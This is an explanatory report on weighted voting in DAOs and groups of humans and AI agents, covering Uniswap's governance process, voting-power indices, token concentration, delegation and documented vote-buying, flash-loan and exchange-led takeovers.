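# Weighting votes by stake or capability in groups of humans and AI agents: how power concentrates and which safeguards hold

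## How weighted voting works, and who votes in a mixed collective

Weighted voting gives some members of a group more votes than others. Shareholders in a company usually get one vote per share. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes a hybrid used by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which gives each of its 191 member countries the same number of basic votes, then adds one vote for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (a reserve asset whose value is based on five currencies) in the country's quota. The quota partly reflects the country's economic strength.

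People cast the votes in these bodies. A mixed collective is a group in which both humans and AI agents hold or cast votes on binding decisions. An AI agent here is a program built on an AI model that can plan and act with little or no supervision, for example by signing a transaction from an account whose keys it controls.

Most of the evidence on how weighted voting works in such groups comes from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members vote, usually with tokens, on rules and funds held in blockchain programs. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so anyone can count the votes. According to Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), DAOs have no widely accepted legal definition, though Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands let them register as legal entities. Their paper, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized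 Autonomous Organizations*, examines the contracts of 48 large DAOs on Ethereum, the blockchain with the most value locked in its programs.

Votes in a DAO come from governance tokens, which are tradable units on a blockchain. The founders decide how many to create and who gets the first ones. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), some typically go to the DAO's treasury, some to contributors and investors, and some to current or potential users in free distributions called airdrops, which favor people who arrived early. After that, anyone can buy more.

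A governance token resembles a share, but each token is interchangeable with every other. A company can rule that shares in its own treasury carry no votes. To do the same, a DAO needs an extra mechanism, usually a registration step that it can withhold from certain accounts. This mechanism can fail. Pahari and colleagues found one DAO where treasury tokens had been able to register, and five where tokens still locked up for future recipients had been able to. The ledger identifies voters only by wallet address. One person can keep many wallets, and an exchange such as Binance can hold the tokens of thousands of customers in its own wallets.

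### From delegation to execution

Uniswap, a set of Ethereum programs for swapping tokens, has a governance token called UNI. In December 2025, UNI holders voted on a plan to charge a protocol fee on trades and use the proceeds to destroy UNI. Adams, Ng and Walsh proposed the plan in *UNIfication* on behalf of the company and the foundation behind Uniswap. It is a useful example because it went through the whole governance process. The waiting times and thresholds below come from the April 2026 version of Uniswap's *Governance Process*.

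Holders of Uniswap's UNI token must assign their votes to an address before those votes can be cast. The address can be their own or that of someone they trust. Someone who casts votes assigned by others is called a delegate. According to Uniswap's *Glossary*, the tokens stay in the holder's wallet, and the holder remains free to sell them and can change the delegation at any time.

A proposal then spends at least seven days on a public forum and five days in a non-binding poll, where it needs 10 million UNI in favor. An address must have 1 million UNI delegated to it to submit the proposal for the binding vote. It submits executable code with a description attached. The UNIfication proposal consisted of eight function calls. One destroyed 100 million UNI from the treasury, three changed settings on the exchange contracts to allow the new fees, one approved 40 million UNI for two years of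 development spending, and three executed legal agreements.

Uniswap imposes a two-day wait between a proposal and the vote, and its contract reads voting weights from a recorded past balance. If current balances counted, a holder could vote, send the tokens to a second wallet and vote again, as OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to widely used template contracts, explains. Compound, a lending DAO, once had a wait of only one block (a matter of seconds). A proposal archived on the voting site Tally lengthened it to two days so that developers could check the code for errors and holders could move tokens or delegations before the voting weights were recorded.

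The vote on UNI proposals lasts seven days. Agora, the site where Uniswap's delegates vote, lists 125.34 million votes for UNIfication and 742.5 against.

To pass, a proposal needs both a majority and a quorum, the minimum participation that makes a vote valid. Quorum rules vary among DAOs. In OpenZeppelin's template, "for" and "abstain" votes both count toward the quorum, and the guide sets it at 4% of all tokens, which it calls the usual figure. Uniswap counts only votes in favor and requires 40 million of them. Compound also requires a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favor, after a three-day vote. Under a rule like Uniswap's, delegates can defeat a proposal by not voting. Two proposals that passed in October 2026 each drew 46.26 million votes for and none against, so either would have failed if delegates with 6.3 million of those votes had not voted.

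The last step is the timelock, a compulsory wait between the passing of a proposal and its execution. Uniswap's lasts two days, which gives members who dislike the result time to take their money out before the change happens. Voting on UNIfication closed on December 25, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025), and the eight calls ran on December 29. No board had to carry out the decision, because anyone can trigger the code once the timelock expires.

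### Three bases for votes

UNIfication went through on votes counted by token, and a group could count them otherwise.

A group could give every member one vote, on the grounds that all members have to live under the decision and so should have equal say. Petróczy cites work by Kurz and colleagues that expresses "one person, one vote" as a condition that can be calculated: before anyone's opinions are known, each person should have the same influence on the result. This is difficult in practice because the group must know who its members are. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 12 have no registration, 34 register wallets without asking for a name, and only two verify identity. In the other 46, one vote per member would in effect mean one vote per wallet. Identity checks also have problems when a member can be copied.

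Stake weighting gives each member votes in proportion to what they own or have locked up. The argument for it is that people with something to lose will vote carefully, and that anyone who wants to sabotage the group must first buy a stake in it. This argument is weaker if the saboteur can sell as soon as the vote closes. For that reason, 15 of the 48 DAOs require holders to lock their tokens before voting (known as staking). Pahari and colleagues report the rationale that holders willing to lock their tokens have interests closer to the DAO's long-term interests.

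Capability weighting allocates votes by measured skill, accuracy or track record, on the ground that members who know more should have more say. DAOs approximate this only through delegation, which is justified partly by the claim that delegates are better informed than the token holders they vote for. They may well be, but a delegate's voting weight still depends on the number of tokens assigned to them rather than any test of what they know.

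Groups can combine equal and weighted voting. The IMF gives every member country the same number of basic votes, plus more votes based on its quota. Two gaming-related DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, let token holders elect a council of seven, and each councillor then has one vote, regardless of how many votes they received.

### Capital and exposure

Two meanings of "stake" are easy to confuse when defending stake weighting. In a DAO, stake is capital, meaning the tokens someone owns or has locked up. In ordinary speech, you have a stake in a decision if it will affect you, which can be true even if you have put in nothing. We call this second meaning exposure.

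UNIfication shows that people could be heavily affected by a vote without having a say in it. On the second version of Uniswap's exchange, people who supply the tokens that others trade against used to earn 0.3% of each trade. With the protocol fee switched on, they earn 0.25%, and the remaining 0.05% goes toward destroying UNI. If trading stays the same, they lose a sixth of their fee income. Suppliers who owned no UNI could not vote on this change, even though UNI holders who had never supplied a token to the exchange could.

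*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) presents a theory of legitimate decisions in which nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorize, and each party's standing is weighted by their stake in the outcome. A decision is authorized if the parties who consent hold at least a set fraction of the total stake of everyone affected. The axiom sets that fraction at 100%, so anyone with any stake has a veto and the weights make no difference. The weights matter only when a group accepts less than unanimity, as nearly every group that votes does.

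To measure a party's exposure to a decision about a shared resource, Farzulla proposes multiplying how steeply the party's welfare changes with the allocation by the size of the change, then dividing by a reference loss common to everyone. These inputs are hard to measure, and the formula assumes that one party's loss is comparable with another's. Stakes can have several dimensions and can depend on the decision under vote, and people who gain votes by reporting a large stake have a reason to exaggerate. Money is a poor substitute because it can miss dignity, rights and irreversible harm. Exposure is even harder to measure for software because, as Farzulla notes, a computational reward may be an engineering signal rather than a measure of the agent's welfare. An AI agent can own tokens, but whether it has any exposure of its own, apart from its owner's, is an open question.

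Token balances, by contrast, are recorded on a public ledger and need no interpretation. This is probably much of the reason DAOs weight votes by capital, but capital does not measure who bears the consequences of a decision.

### Share of votes is not voting power

Farzulla also warns that formally equal votes can be unequally effective, for example when someone controls the agenda or holds a veto. Even without such factors, arithmetic alone can give a member more or less influence than their share of the votes suggests. Voting power is the chance that a member's votes decide the outcome, and its most common measure is the Banzhaf index. The procedure in Moravian University's *Calculating Power* is to list every winning coalition, count how often each member is critical (the coalition would lose without them), and divide each member's count by the total for all members.

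Suppose three members, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. No member can win alone, and B and C together fall one vote short. The three winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three members.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Left if A quits | Left if B quits | Left if C quits | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | 49, loses | 50, loses | n/a | A, B |
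| A and C | 51 | 1, loses | n/a | 50, loses | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | 50, loses | 51, wins | 99, wins | A |

A is critical three times, B once and C once, for a total of five, so the index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. B has forty-nine times as many votes as C but the same power, because either one can form a majority with A, but the two cannot form one without A.

The same count gives the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome. The other two members can vote in four ways, and if all four are equally likely, A's vote decides in three of them, while B's and C's each decide in one. If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C can no longer win together, B becomes indispensable, and the index changes to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, although the weights are unchanged. C then has votes but no influence on any outcome, as Luxembourg did in the Council of what became the European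 Union from 1958 to 1972. Petróczy's proposal for the IMF relies on this sensitivity to the threshold. Governments find it hard to renegotiate weights, but a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring the members' power closest to the weights they already have.

DAOs tend to have a few large holders and many small ones, which makes the choice of power index matter a great deal. Petróczy works out the case of one member with 20% of the votes, equal small members sharing the rest, and a 50% threshold. The large member has about 48% of the Banzhaf power with 50 small members, 74% with 100, and 99.9% with 300. A rival measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the chance that a member's votes bring a coalition over the threshold when members join in random order. For the large member, it stays near 25% in all three cases. The gap arises because the Banzhaf index treats all combinations of yes and no votes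 as equally likely. Under that assumption, the votes of hundreds of small members split almost evenly, so the large member nearly always decides the outcome. Petróczy prefers Banzhaf for groups like this, citing evidence that Shapley–Shubik understates the largest member's actual influence. Still, the Banzhaf result depends heavily on the small members voting independently.

Using voting records avoids the assumption. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) distinguishes potential power, which is how often a delegate could have changed a result by voting the other way, from exercised power, which is how often the delegate's vote did change it. In Compound, four of the largest delegates shared most of the potential power, an early sign of the concentration that later studies measured more widely. Their exercised power was far smaller, and large delegates in Uniswap also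 very rarely exercised their power.

### What is different about an AI agent

A voting contract checks a digital signature, which a program can produce as well as a person can. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent on a blockchain as having five parts: an identifier, the cryptographic keys it controls, its declared capabilities (such as governance voting), its underlying AI model, and a level of autonomy ranging from assistant to fully automatic.

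AI agents are cheap to copy, and one operator can run the same program under a hundred identifiers, each with its own keys. Even an Ethereum account that is itself a small contract, which is more elaborate than an ordinary account, costs only about 18 times as much to create as a simple transfer costs to send. A hundred copies get a hundred votes if each account has one vote, but they add no voting power if votes are proportional to tokens, because they must divide one holding among them.

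Agents can also read and vote on every proposal for as long as someone pays to run them. DAOs vote often and people miss some votes, which is partly why delegation exists. When other members don't vote, an agent's share of the votes cast grows. If the members who vote hold only 10% of the tokens in total, one of them with 6% has a majority.

Many agents may also run on the same model. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the identifier and the model are separate entries, so any number of identifiers, belonging to owners who have never met, can point to one model. The agents' instructions may differ enough to make them disagree. If they don't, the Banzhaf figures no longer apply, because they assume that members vote independently. In Petróczy's example with 100 small members, the member with 20% of the votes holds about three quarters of the power. If those 100 members were agents that always reached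 the same answer, they would form a single block with 80% of the votes, and the large holder would have no power.

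## How voting power concentrates when votes follow tokens

When a DAO gives every token one vote, a small group usually casts most of the votes, and its share of the votes is larger than its share of the tokens. A few holders own much of the supply from the start. Many others never register or don't vote, and some assign their votes to delegates who already have many.

The table shows how many Uniswap tokens drop out before votes are cast. Pahari and colleagues counted the tokens on September 1, 2025. The last row gives the votes cast on the UNIfication proposal that December.

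| Uniswap's tokens | Millions of UNI |
|---|---|
| Issued | 1,000 |
| In the treasury | 371 |
| Outstanding (neither in the treasury nor locked up for future recipients) | 629 |
| Registered to vote | 192 |
| Votes cast on UNIfication | 125 |

Half of the votes cast on UNIfication equaled about 10% of the outstanding tokens, even though turnout was higher than usual. The two proposals that passed in October 2026 with 46.26 million votes each would have failed if a single holder of about 7% of the outstanding tokens had voted against them.

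### Who owns the tokens

Pahari and colleagues selected their 48 DAOs from those with the largest treasuries in May 2024. They included only DAOs that admitted anyone who bought or earned tokens and that had held a vote in the previous six months. They counted tokens from a full copy of the ledger. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

Many of these DAOs run large financial services, so voting power may be spread differently in other kinds. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 DAOs of many types for *Future of Algorithmic Organization* and found that voting power was more evenly spread in social DAOs than in investment and infrastructure ones.

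Founders create some of the inequality when they first hand out tokens. Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, cite figures from the investment firm Pantera Capital showing that early investors receive about 29% of the tokens that go to eligible voters, and core teams about 21%. Uniswap set aside 40% of its UNI tokens for its team, investors and advisers, gave away 15% in an airdrop, and put the rest in its treasury.

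The Uniswap allocation comes from *Who to regulate?*, a working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in March 2026 without adopting its views. It covers Uniswap, the lending platforms Aave and MakerDAO, and Ampleforth, which issues a currency whose supply adjusts to steady its price. The data are over three years old, from November 2022 and May 2023. On both dates, each protocol's 100 largest addresses held more than 80% of its governance tokens. According to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, the top five held about half in Aave and Uniswap, and about 36% in MakerDAO.

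These figures overstate the concentration of votes, because some of the largest addresses belong to treasuries, which normally can't vote. The Defiant reports that addresses linked to Uniswap itself held 43% of UNI. Born and colleagues could not tell how much of such holdings belonged to treasuries and how much to founders and developers, who can vote.

Counting by address can also understate concentration, since one owner may have many addresses. Born and colleagues combined nine addresses belonging to the exchange Binance, which they could do only because the addresses had public labels.

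### Unregistered tokens and exchanges

Pahari and colleagues report that in the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered 21% of outstanding tokens on average. The 21% seems to be a share of all issued tokens, including those in treasuries, because it matches the average of the figures they give on that basis. The share of outstanding tokens would then be somewhat higher. In Uniswap, for example, the 192 million registered tokens are 19% of those issued and 31% of those outstanding.

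Three DAOs pull the average up. Nouns and DxDAO register every token automatically, and Nexus Mutual lets people own tokens only after an identity check. Without these three, the average is about 15%. Goldfinch is at the other extreme. It lets anyone own tokens but checks the identity of those who want to vote, and its holders had registered only 0.43% of their tokens.

Pahari and colleagues conclude that registration itself concentrates power. Registration shrinks the electorate, but some holders who don't register might not have voted anyway. Comparing a DAO before and after it introduced registration would provide better evidence.

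Many of the missing tokens are in exchanges' wallets. On average, exchanges held over 10% of a DAO's outstanding tokens, and automated markets and lending programs held another 3.5%. In 14 of the 36 DAOs with registration, these wallets contained more tokens than holders had registered to vote.

An exchange can decide votes with tokens that its customers paid for. If it doesn't vote, those tokens aren't counted and everyone else's votes count for more. In October 2022, Binance registered UNI from its wallets and became one of the largest voters in Uniswap. After a public outcry, it withdrew the registration and called it a mistake. Lido, a DAO that runs a service for earning rewards on ether, has no registration step. Binance is the largest holder of Lido's tokens, and Pahari and colleagues think this stake would let Binance guarantee the result of a vote.

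Who should vote with deposited tokens depends partly on who owns them, which the law hasn't settled. In the bankruptcies of the lender Celsius and the exchange FTX, depositors counted as unsecured creditors, as if they had lent their tokens to the company. Pahari and colleagues propose that exchanges pass votes on to customers in proportion to their holdings, much as some stockbrokers do. This requires a single wallet to be able to split its votes among many delegates, which most DAO contracts don't allow.

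### Low turnout

Cong and colleagues measured turnout on Snapshot, a website where DAO members vote without paying transaction fees. They took 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs, made between 2020 and 2024, keeping only those in the top quarter of their DAO by number of votes. Even on these proposals, turnout averaged 6.3% of the tokens in circulation, compared with about 70% to 80% of shares in US public companies.

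On an average proposal, the top tenth of voters cast 76.2% of the votes, and the largest voter alone cast 37.5%. At average turnout, a voter would need only about 2.4% of the tokens in circulation to cast that 37.5%.

Cong and colleagues compare this with public companies, where the largest shareholder owns 26% on average. But that is a share of all stock, while the DAO figure is a share of the votes cast. Low turnout therefore accounts for much of the concentration in the DAOs. Token ownership could be less concentrated than stock ownership in a typical company and still produce these results.

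Most members have little reason to vote. They must understand a technical and financial proposal, they rarely get paid for it, and they benefit from a good decision whether or not they vote. At a turnout of 6.3%, an AI agent that always votes could be the largest voter with only 2% or 3% of the tokens.

Sharma and colleagues found that voting power was more equal in DAOs where more small holders took part. This is partly arithmetic, because adding small voters reduces the large voters' share of the total. We can't tell from this finding whether concentration discourages small holders from voting or their absence causes the concentration.

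### When delegation concentrates votes further

Delegation could spread votes out if a large holder who doesn't want to vote divided the votes among several people who do. Pahari and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing the combined voting power of the top ten voters with and without delegation.

Delegation raised the top ten's share most in Gitcoin, a DAO that funds open-source software, where it rose by 19.5 percentage points. The increase was more than five points in a fifth of the DAOs. Delegation made almost no difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, because few holders used it. Votes became less concentrated only in 0x, a trading protocol, which was also the only DAO in the study that let a wallet divide its votes among several delegates.

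Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, examined delegation records up to June 2025. Sixteen delegates held half of all delegated votes in Uniswap, and 13 did in Compound. In the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for wallet addresses, one delegate held half. ENS may be a special case. Pahari and colleagues identify it as the only DAO where treasury tokens had been registered to vote, and this delegate may hold those votes.

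Most Uniswap delegations only register a holder's own tokens for voting. Of the 49,635 delegations that Messias and Ide mapped, 45,664 were from an address to itself. Thousands of holders therefore kept their own votes, but 16 delegates still held half of the voting power.

Messias and Ide attribute part of this to how people find delegates. By default, the voting site Tally lists delegates by voting power, so new holders see the biggest ones first. This explanation is plausible, given research on how rankings affect what people buy online, but they did not test whether a different order would change people's choices. They also cite work by Bongaerts and colleagues, who found that Uniswap delegates with successful proposals tended to gain votes. Some holders may therefore choose delegates for their record.

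Holders might not mind this concentration if their delegates wanted what they want. Messias and Ide say that delegates often don't, but their evidence is thin. They matched 391 voters to posts on governance forums, used a language model to extract each voter's interests, and sorted the voters into five groups by interest, such as finance or governance principles. This shows that active members care about different things, but not how many holders chose a delegate who disagreed with them. People who post on forums are also probably unlike the majority who don't.

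### Does concentration harm a DAO?

A large holder may want something that is bad for everyone else. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, model a platform with one large holder, called a whale, and many small holders who use the platform. A proposal would give the whale a private benefit but make the platform less valuable to everyone. The small holders vote against it, so to pass it the whale needs a majority of the tokens.

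The whale buys exactly as many tokens as it lacks, because trading gets more expensive the more it buys. The cost rises with the square of the amount traded. The whale must also sell everything by a deadline, and it now has more to sell. It goes ahead if

private benefit > θ × P × y + extra trading costs,

where θ is the fraction of the platform's value that the proposal destroys, P is the value of all tokens together, and y is the whale's initial share of them. The first term on the right is the whale's loss on the tokens it already had.

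The table shows this calculation with values from one of Han and colleagues' plots. The tokens are worth 4 in total, and the proposal destroys half of that value.

| Whale's initial share | Loss on its own tokens | Extra trading costs | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.14 | 1.74 |

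The whale is most dangerous with about 40% of the tokens, because it can cheaply buy the rest of a majority while other people still bear most of the damage. It would pass a proposal that destroys 2 units of value to gain little more than 1 unit for itself. With 80%, it already has control, but it would bear too much of the damage for such a proposal to be worthwhile.

The model assumes all the small holders vote. When turnout is 6%, a whale can win with a far smaller stake, and so risks much less of its own money. The most dangerous share of tokens in a real DAO is therefore probably well below 40%.

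Han and colleagues tested the model on 570 DAOs, using Snapshot votes from July 2020 to September 2024. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the voters' shares. It is 1 if one voter casts every vote and 0.5 if two voters each cast half. The HHI averaged 0.32 across the DAOs, and the top three voters cast an average of 67.6% of the votes. They then compared each DAO's HHI with the following week's growth in the value of assets deposited with it.

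Growth was slower after weeks with more concentrated voting. Han and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in HHI (0.27) went with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in weekly growth. This figure omits the squared term in their equation, which weakens the effect as concentration rises. With that term included, a DAO whose HHI rose from the average of 0.32 to about 0.60 would lose roughly 1.2 points of weekly growth. Above 0.67, more concentration went with faster growth, which fits the idea that a very large holder has too much to lose.

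The analysis compares each DAO with itself over time, so lasting differences between DAOs can't explain the result. Trouble at a DAO still could, if small holders stop voting first and depositors leave a week later. To better isolate the cause, Han and colleagues used airdrops, which spread tokens more widely and were followed by a 0.07 drop in HHI in the 138 DAOs that held one. They predicted each DAO's HHI from the timing of its airdrop, its size and its token price, then repeated the analysis with the predicted values.

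They describe the results as similar. But taken at face value, the new coefficients imply that the effect changes direction at an HHI of about 0.17, which is below the average. For a typical DAO, more concentration would then go with faster growth. Airdrops are also an imperfect test, since a DAO chooses when to hold one and free tokens can attract users for reasons unrelated to voting. The study gives good evidence that concentrated voting and slow growth tend to occur together over much of the range, but only weak evidence that one causes the other.

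Three things softened the link, as the model predicts:

- **Size.** Concentration went with a smaller loss of growth on larger platforms, where a whale's own tokens lose more if the service suffers.
- **Tokens that are hard to trade.** These make it expensive to buy a majority. When the top three voters cast less than half of the votes, DAOs with less tradable tokens grew faster. When the top three already had half, this advantage disappeared.
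- **Locked tokens.** Deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points a week faster in DAOs that based votes on staked tokens, many of them locked for a set time. The number of users also grew faster, so the result isn't just a matter of counting the locked tokens as deposits. Still, a gap of 5.6 points every week would leave one DAO with about 17 times the deposits of an otherwise identical one after a year. An effect that large is unlikely to last.

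### Trading before a proposal

Members with influence over a DAO can also profit from knowing what it will vote on next. Cong and colleagues looked at trades by the top tenth of voters and by the people listed on a DAO's Snapshot page as managers of its proposals. These managers, who are probably members of the core team, created about half of the proposals in the sample, and 97.5% of those passed.

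Over the 15 days after each trade, managers' market-adjusted returns were 9.5 percentage points higher on trades they made in the 30 days before a proposal appeared than on trades they made afterward. They bought more before proposals that coincided with a rise in the token's price, but not before those that coincided with a fall. The top voters bought before both kinds of proposal and made no significant short-term profit, so they were probably buying to gain votes.

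When the same token carries both votes and value, it is hard to tell whether people trade it for votes or for profit. Compound makes the two easier to separate because people who deposit money there receive a different token that earns interest but carries no vote. About six days before a proposal reached the discussion forum, voters' transactions in these tokens rose to roughly 6.5 times the usual level. The voters can't have made these trades to gain votes, but Cong and colleagues had no price data to show whether the trades made money.

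Managers' advantage was about 16 points in the quarter of DAOs with the most concentrated voting and close to zero in the quarter with the least. It was also 18.5 points in the smallest DAOs and close to zero in the largest, so the link with concentration may partly reflect DAO size. The advantage disappeared on proposals that allowed delegation, even though delegation concentrates votes. Delegates may watch managers more closely than scattered token holders do.

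Cong and colleagues found that the quarter of DAOs with the most trading before proposals also lost more deposits in two crises than the quarter with the least. After the cryptocurrency Luna crashed in May 2022, deposits in the first group fell by about 17% relative to the second, and after FTX collapsed that November, by about 36%. (The paper gives 18.9% and 44.6%, but these are differences in logarithms, which overstate the percentage falls.) The crashes came from outside, so the DAOs' own votes didn't cause them. But the study grouped DAOs by trading rather than by concentration, and Cong and colleagues advise caution about cause. Depositors may have left the first group because its tokens were riskier in other ways.

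### The case for large holders

Large holders have a reason to pay attention to proposals. Suppose a bad proposal would reduce the value of a token by 1%. Someone with $500 of tokens would lose $5, which isn't worth an evening reading code. Someone with $50 million would lose $500,000 and could afford to hire an expert. Economists have long made this argument about large shareholders, who can correct the mistakes of a company's managers when small shareholders won't bother.

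Members' attention to proposals matters because a DAO's code carries out any proposal that passes. Indexed Finance, a DAO that offered baskets of tokens, nearly lost money from its treasury to a malicious proposal that few members had noticed. A prominent member warned the others, and enough people voted against it at the last minute to block it.

Concentrated voting power can also help a DAO act quickly in an emergency. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of a digital dollar whose issuer had reserves at the bank. MakerDAO's voters passed emergency limits within 48 hours. A DAO that had to wait for thousands of small holders to vote would probably have taken longer.

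DAOs also rely on large holders to reach quorum. If Uniswap had the average turnout that Cong and colleagues found, it would collect about 39.6 million votes, just short of the 40 million it needs in favor. Without the largest voter's 37.5% of those votes, it would have fewer than 25 million. DAOs could lower their quorums to rely less on large holders, but an attacker would then need fewer votes to pass a proposal unnoticed.

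Large voters do not often impose a result on everyone else either. In Cong and colleagues' sample, the winning option received 84% of the votes on average, and earlier work on Compound and Uniswap found that large delegates rarely changed an outcome. These findings do not cover proposals that nobody put forward because a large voter was sure to oppose them.

The argument about attention applies to people who own the tokens they vote with, and many of the biggest voters don't own theirs. Born and colleagues found that the top voters in their four DAOs were mostly delegates, and they could not identify about a third of these top voters. Bongaerts and colleagues found that Uniswap delegates with few tokens of their own attracted a disproportionate share of votes. Such a delegate can supply the quorum but loses little if the token's price falls. The same would be true of an AI delegate that votes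 on every proposal and owns no tokens.

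## How votes are bought, borrowed and rented

Someone who wants to win a DAO vote without owning enough tokens can buy more tokens, borrow them, or pay holders for the use of their votes. Buying ties up the most money and exposes the buyer to a fall in the token's price. Borrowing removes most of that exposure, and renting votes needs very little money.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), covers 28 attacks and other incidents. In 14 of them, someone used a large number of tokens that they had bought, borrowed or already held. Only four involved paying for votes. Nine exploited voting websites or inattentive voters, nine exploited faulty code, and some combined several methods. The researchers found these cases by searching news, audits and social media, so the count doesn't show how often a typical DAO is attacked. It also predates most of the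 trade in rented votes.

### Buying tokens

An attacker who buys tokens pays the market price and trading fees, votes, and then sells. They lose money if the price falls before they sell, unless they can hedge with derivatives. To profit, they need a proposal that pays them more than the fees and any loss on the tokens, usually by giving them the treasury or letting them create new tokens.

The malicious proposal at Indexed Finance in November 2023, which members narrowly voted down, followed this pattern. The attacker bought tokens over ten hours, voted, and sold them before the vote closed. Six days after the first attempt, a second attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the members. The members' only remaining defense was their own proposal to lock the treasury forever. It would execute before the attacker's proposal, and the attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote it down. Nobody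 wanted the treasury locked, so the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. At Build Finance, an attacker lost one vote, moved the tokens to a new wallet and tried again the next day. Nobody noticed the second attempt, and the attacker took the equivalent of $470,000.

In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, holders voted with an average of only 5% of all tokens, but even 5% can be hard to buy quickly. The tokens for sale on Uniswap exceeded the usual number of votes cast in only two of the DAOs. The Uniswap figure understates the supply because it leaves out exchanges such as Binance.

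*Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimates what it would have cost to buy enough tokens to reverse each past vote on four platforms, and finds no sign that the cost rose over time. The estimate assumes that nobody else changes their vote, but a sudden purchase might alarm other members into voting.

A patient buyer can accumulate tokens more quietly. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy built up a position in COMP, Compound's governance token, and used the votes to approve a payout of $24 million in COMP. Humpy gave up the payout within days, in return for a plan to share Compound's income with people who staked COMP. *Slaying the Dragon* also covers this episode. The $24 million figure comes from CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, which misdates the episode to 2021.

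### Borrowing tokens

Someone who borrows tokens to vote puts up collateral, pays interest, and later returns the same number of tokens. If the vote halves the token's price, the lender gets back tokens worth half as much. The borrower can therefore vote without bearing the price risk that is supposed to make token holders careful.

In early 2022 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain TRON, allegedly borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token to influence a vote. He returned it after members noticed. A few days later, observers accused him of trying the same thing at Compound, where the proposal failed.

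Some lenders offer flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital dollar, let people vote with tokens they had held for only a moment. On April 17, 2022, an attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion and used it to get two thirds of the votes. An emergency rule allowed a majority of that size to execute a proposal immediately. The attacker had presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but its code drained Beanstalk's funds. The attack caused about $182 million in losses, and the attacker kept about $76 million.

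The loan worked because voting, execution and repayment could all happen in one transaction. Counting balances from before the vote, as Uniswap does, prevents this, but someone could still take out an ordinary loan earlier.

An exchange already holds its customers' tokens, so it can vote with them without taking out a loan. Exchanges used such tokens to help Sun take over Steem, a blockchain for social media. Steem's token holders elect 20 block producers, who run its servers and can change its rules if 17 of them agree. Each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and their full stake counts toward each one. Whoever votes with the most tokens can therefore fill all 20 seats rather than a proportional share.

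*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the takeover of Steem. In early 2020, Sun bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website, along with coins that made up about 20% of the supply. Steemit had promised never to vote with these coins, and the block producers enforced that promise in code by freezing the coins' votes. On March 2, new producers replaced all 20 existing ones within an hour and lifted the freeze.

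Binance, Huobi and Poloniex had together staked over 42 million of Steem's coins for the vote, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Many of the coins belonged to customers who hadn't chosen to vote. Because Steem locks staked coins, these customers faced a wait of up to 13 weeks for withdrawals. The winners of the vote could change the lock-up rules, and Steemit planned to shorten the wait to between one and three days.

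The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had thought he was approving a routine upgrade and that Binance "didn't take a penny." Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, still called the episode a "de facto bribe attack," because exchanges give customers convenience and get the use of the customers' votes in return.

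The original producers left to start Hive, a copy of Steem without Steemit's coins. Li and colleagues found that voting power was least concentrated on Steem before the takeover, more concentrated on Hive, and most concentrated on Steem after the takeover.

### Renting votes

Renting gives someone the use of a vote without ownership of the token. On LobbyFi, a marketplace for votes, holders delegate their votes to the platform, which sells them as a block, one proposal at a time. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, describe two ways to buy the block. A buyer can pay a fixed price for it, or people on each side of a proposal can bid against each other. If the bids don't reach a tenth of the fixed price, LobbyFi abstains. Sellers keep their tokens and can withdraw their votes at any time. Buyers put up no collateral and lose nothing if the token's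 price falls.

LobbyFi has been most active in Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records them on Ethereum. In early 2025 one wallet delegated about 18 million of Arbitrum's ARB tokens to LobbyFi, raising LobbyFi's share of the votes cast from about 1% to more than 10%. Over the next two months, LobbyFi priced this block of votes at between 0.45 and 18.85 ether, never more than about 0.5% of the value of the tokens behind it.

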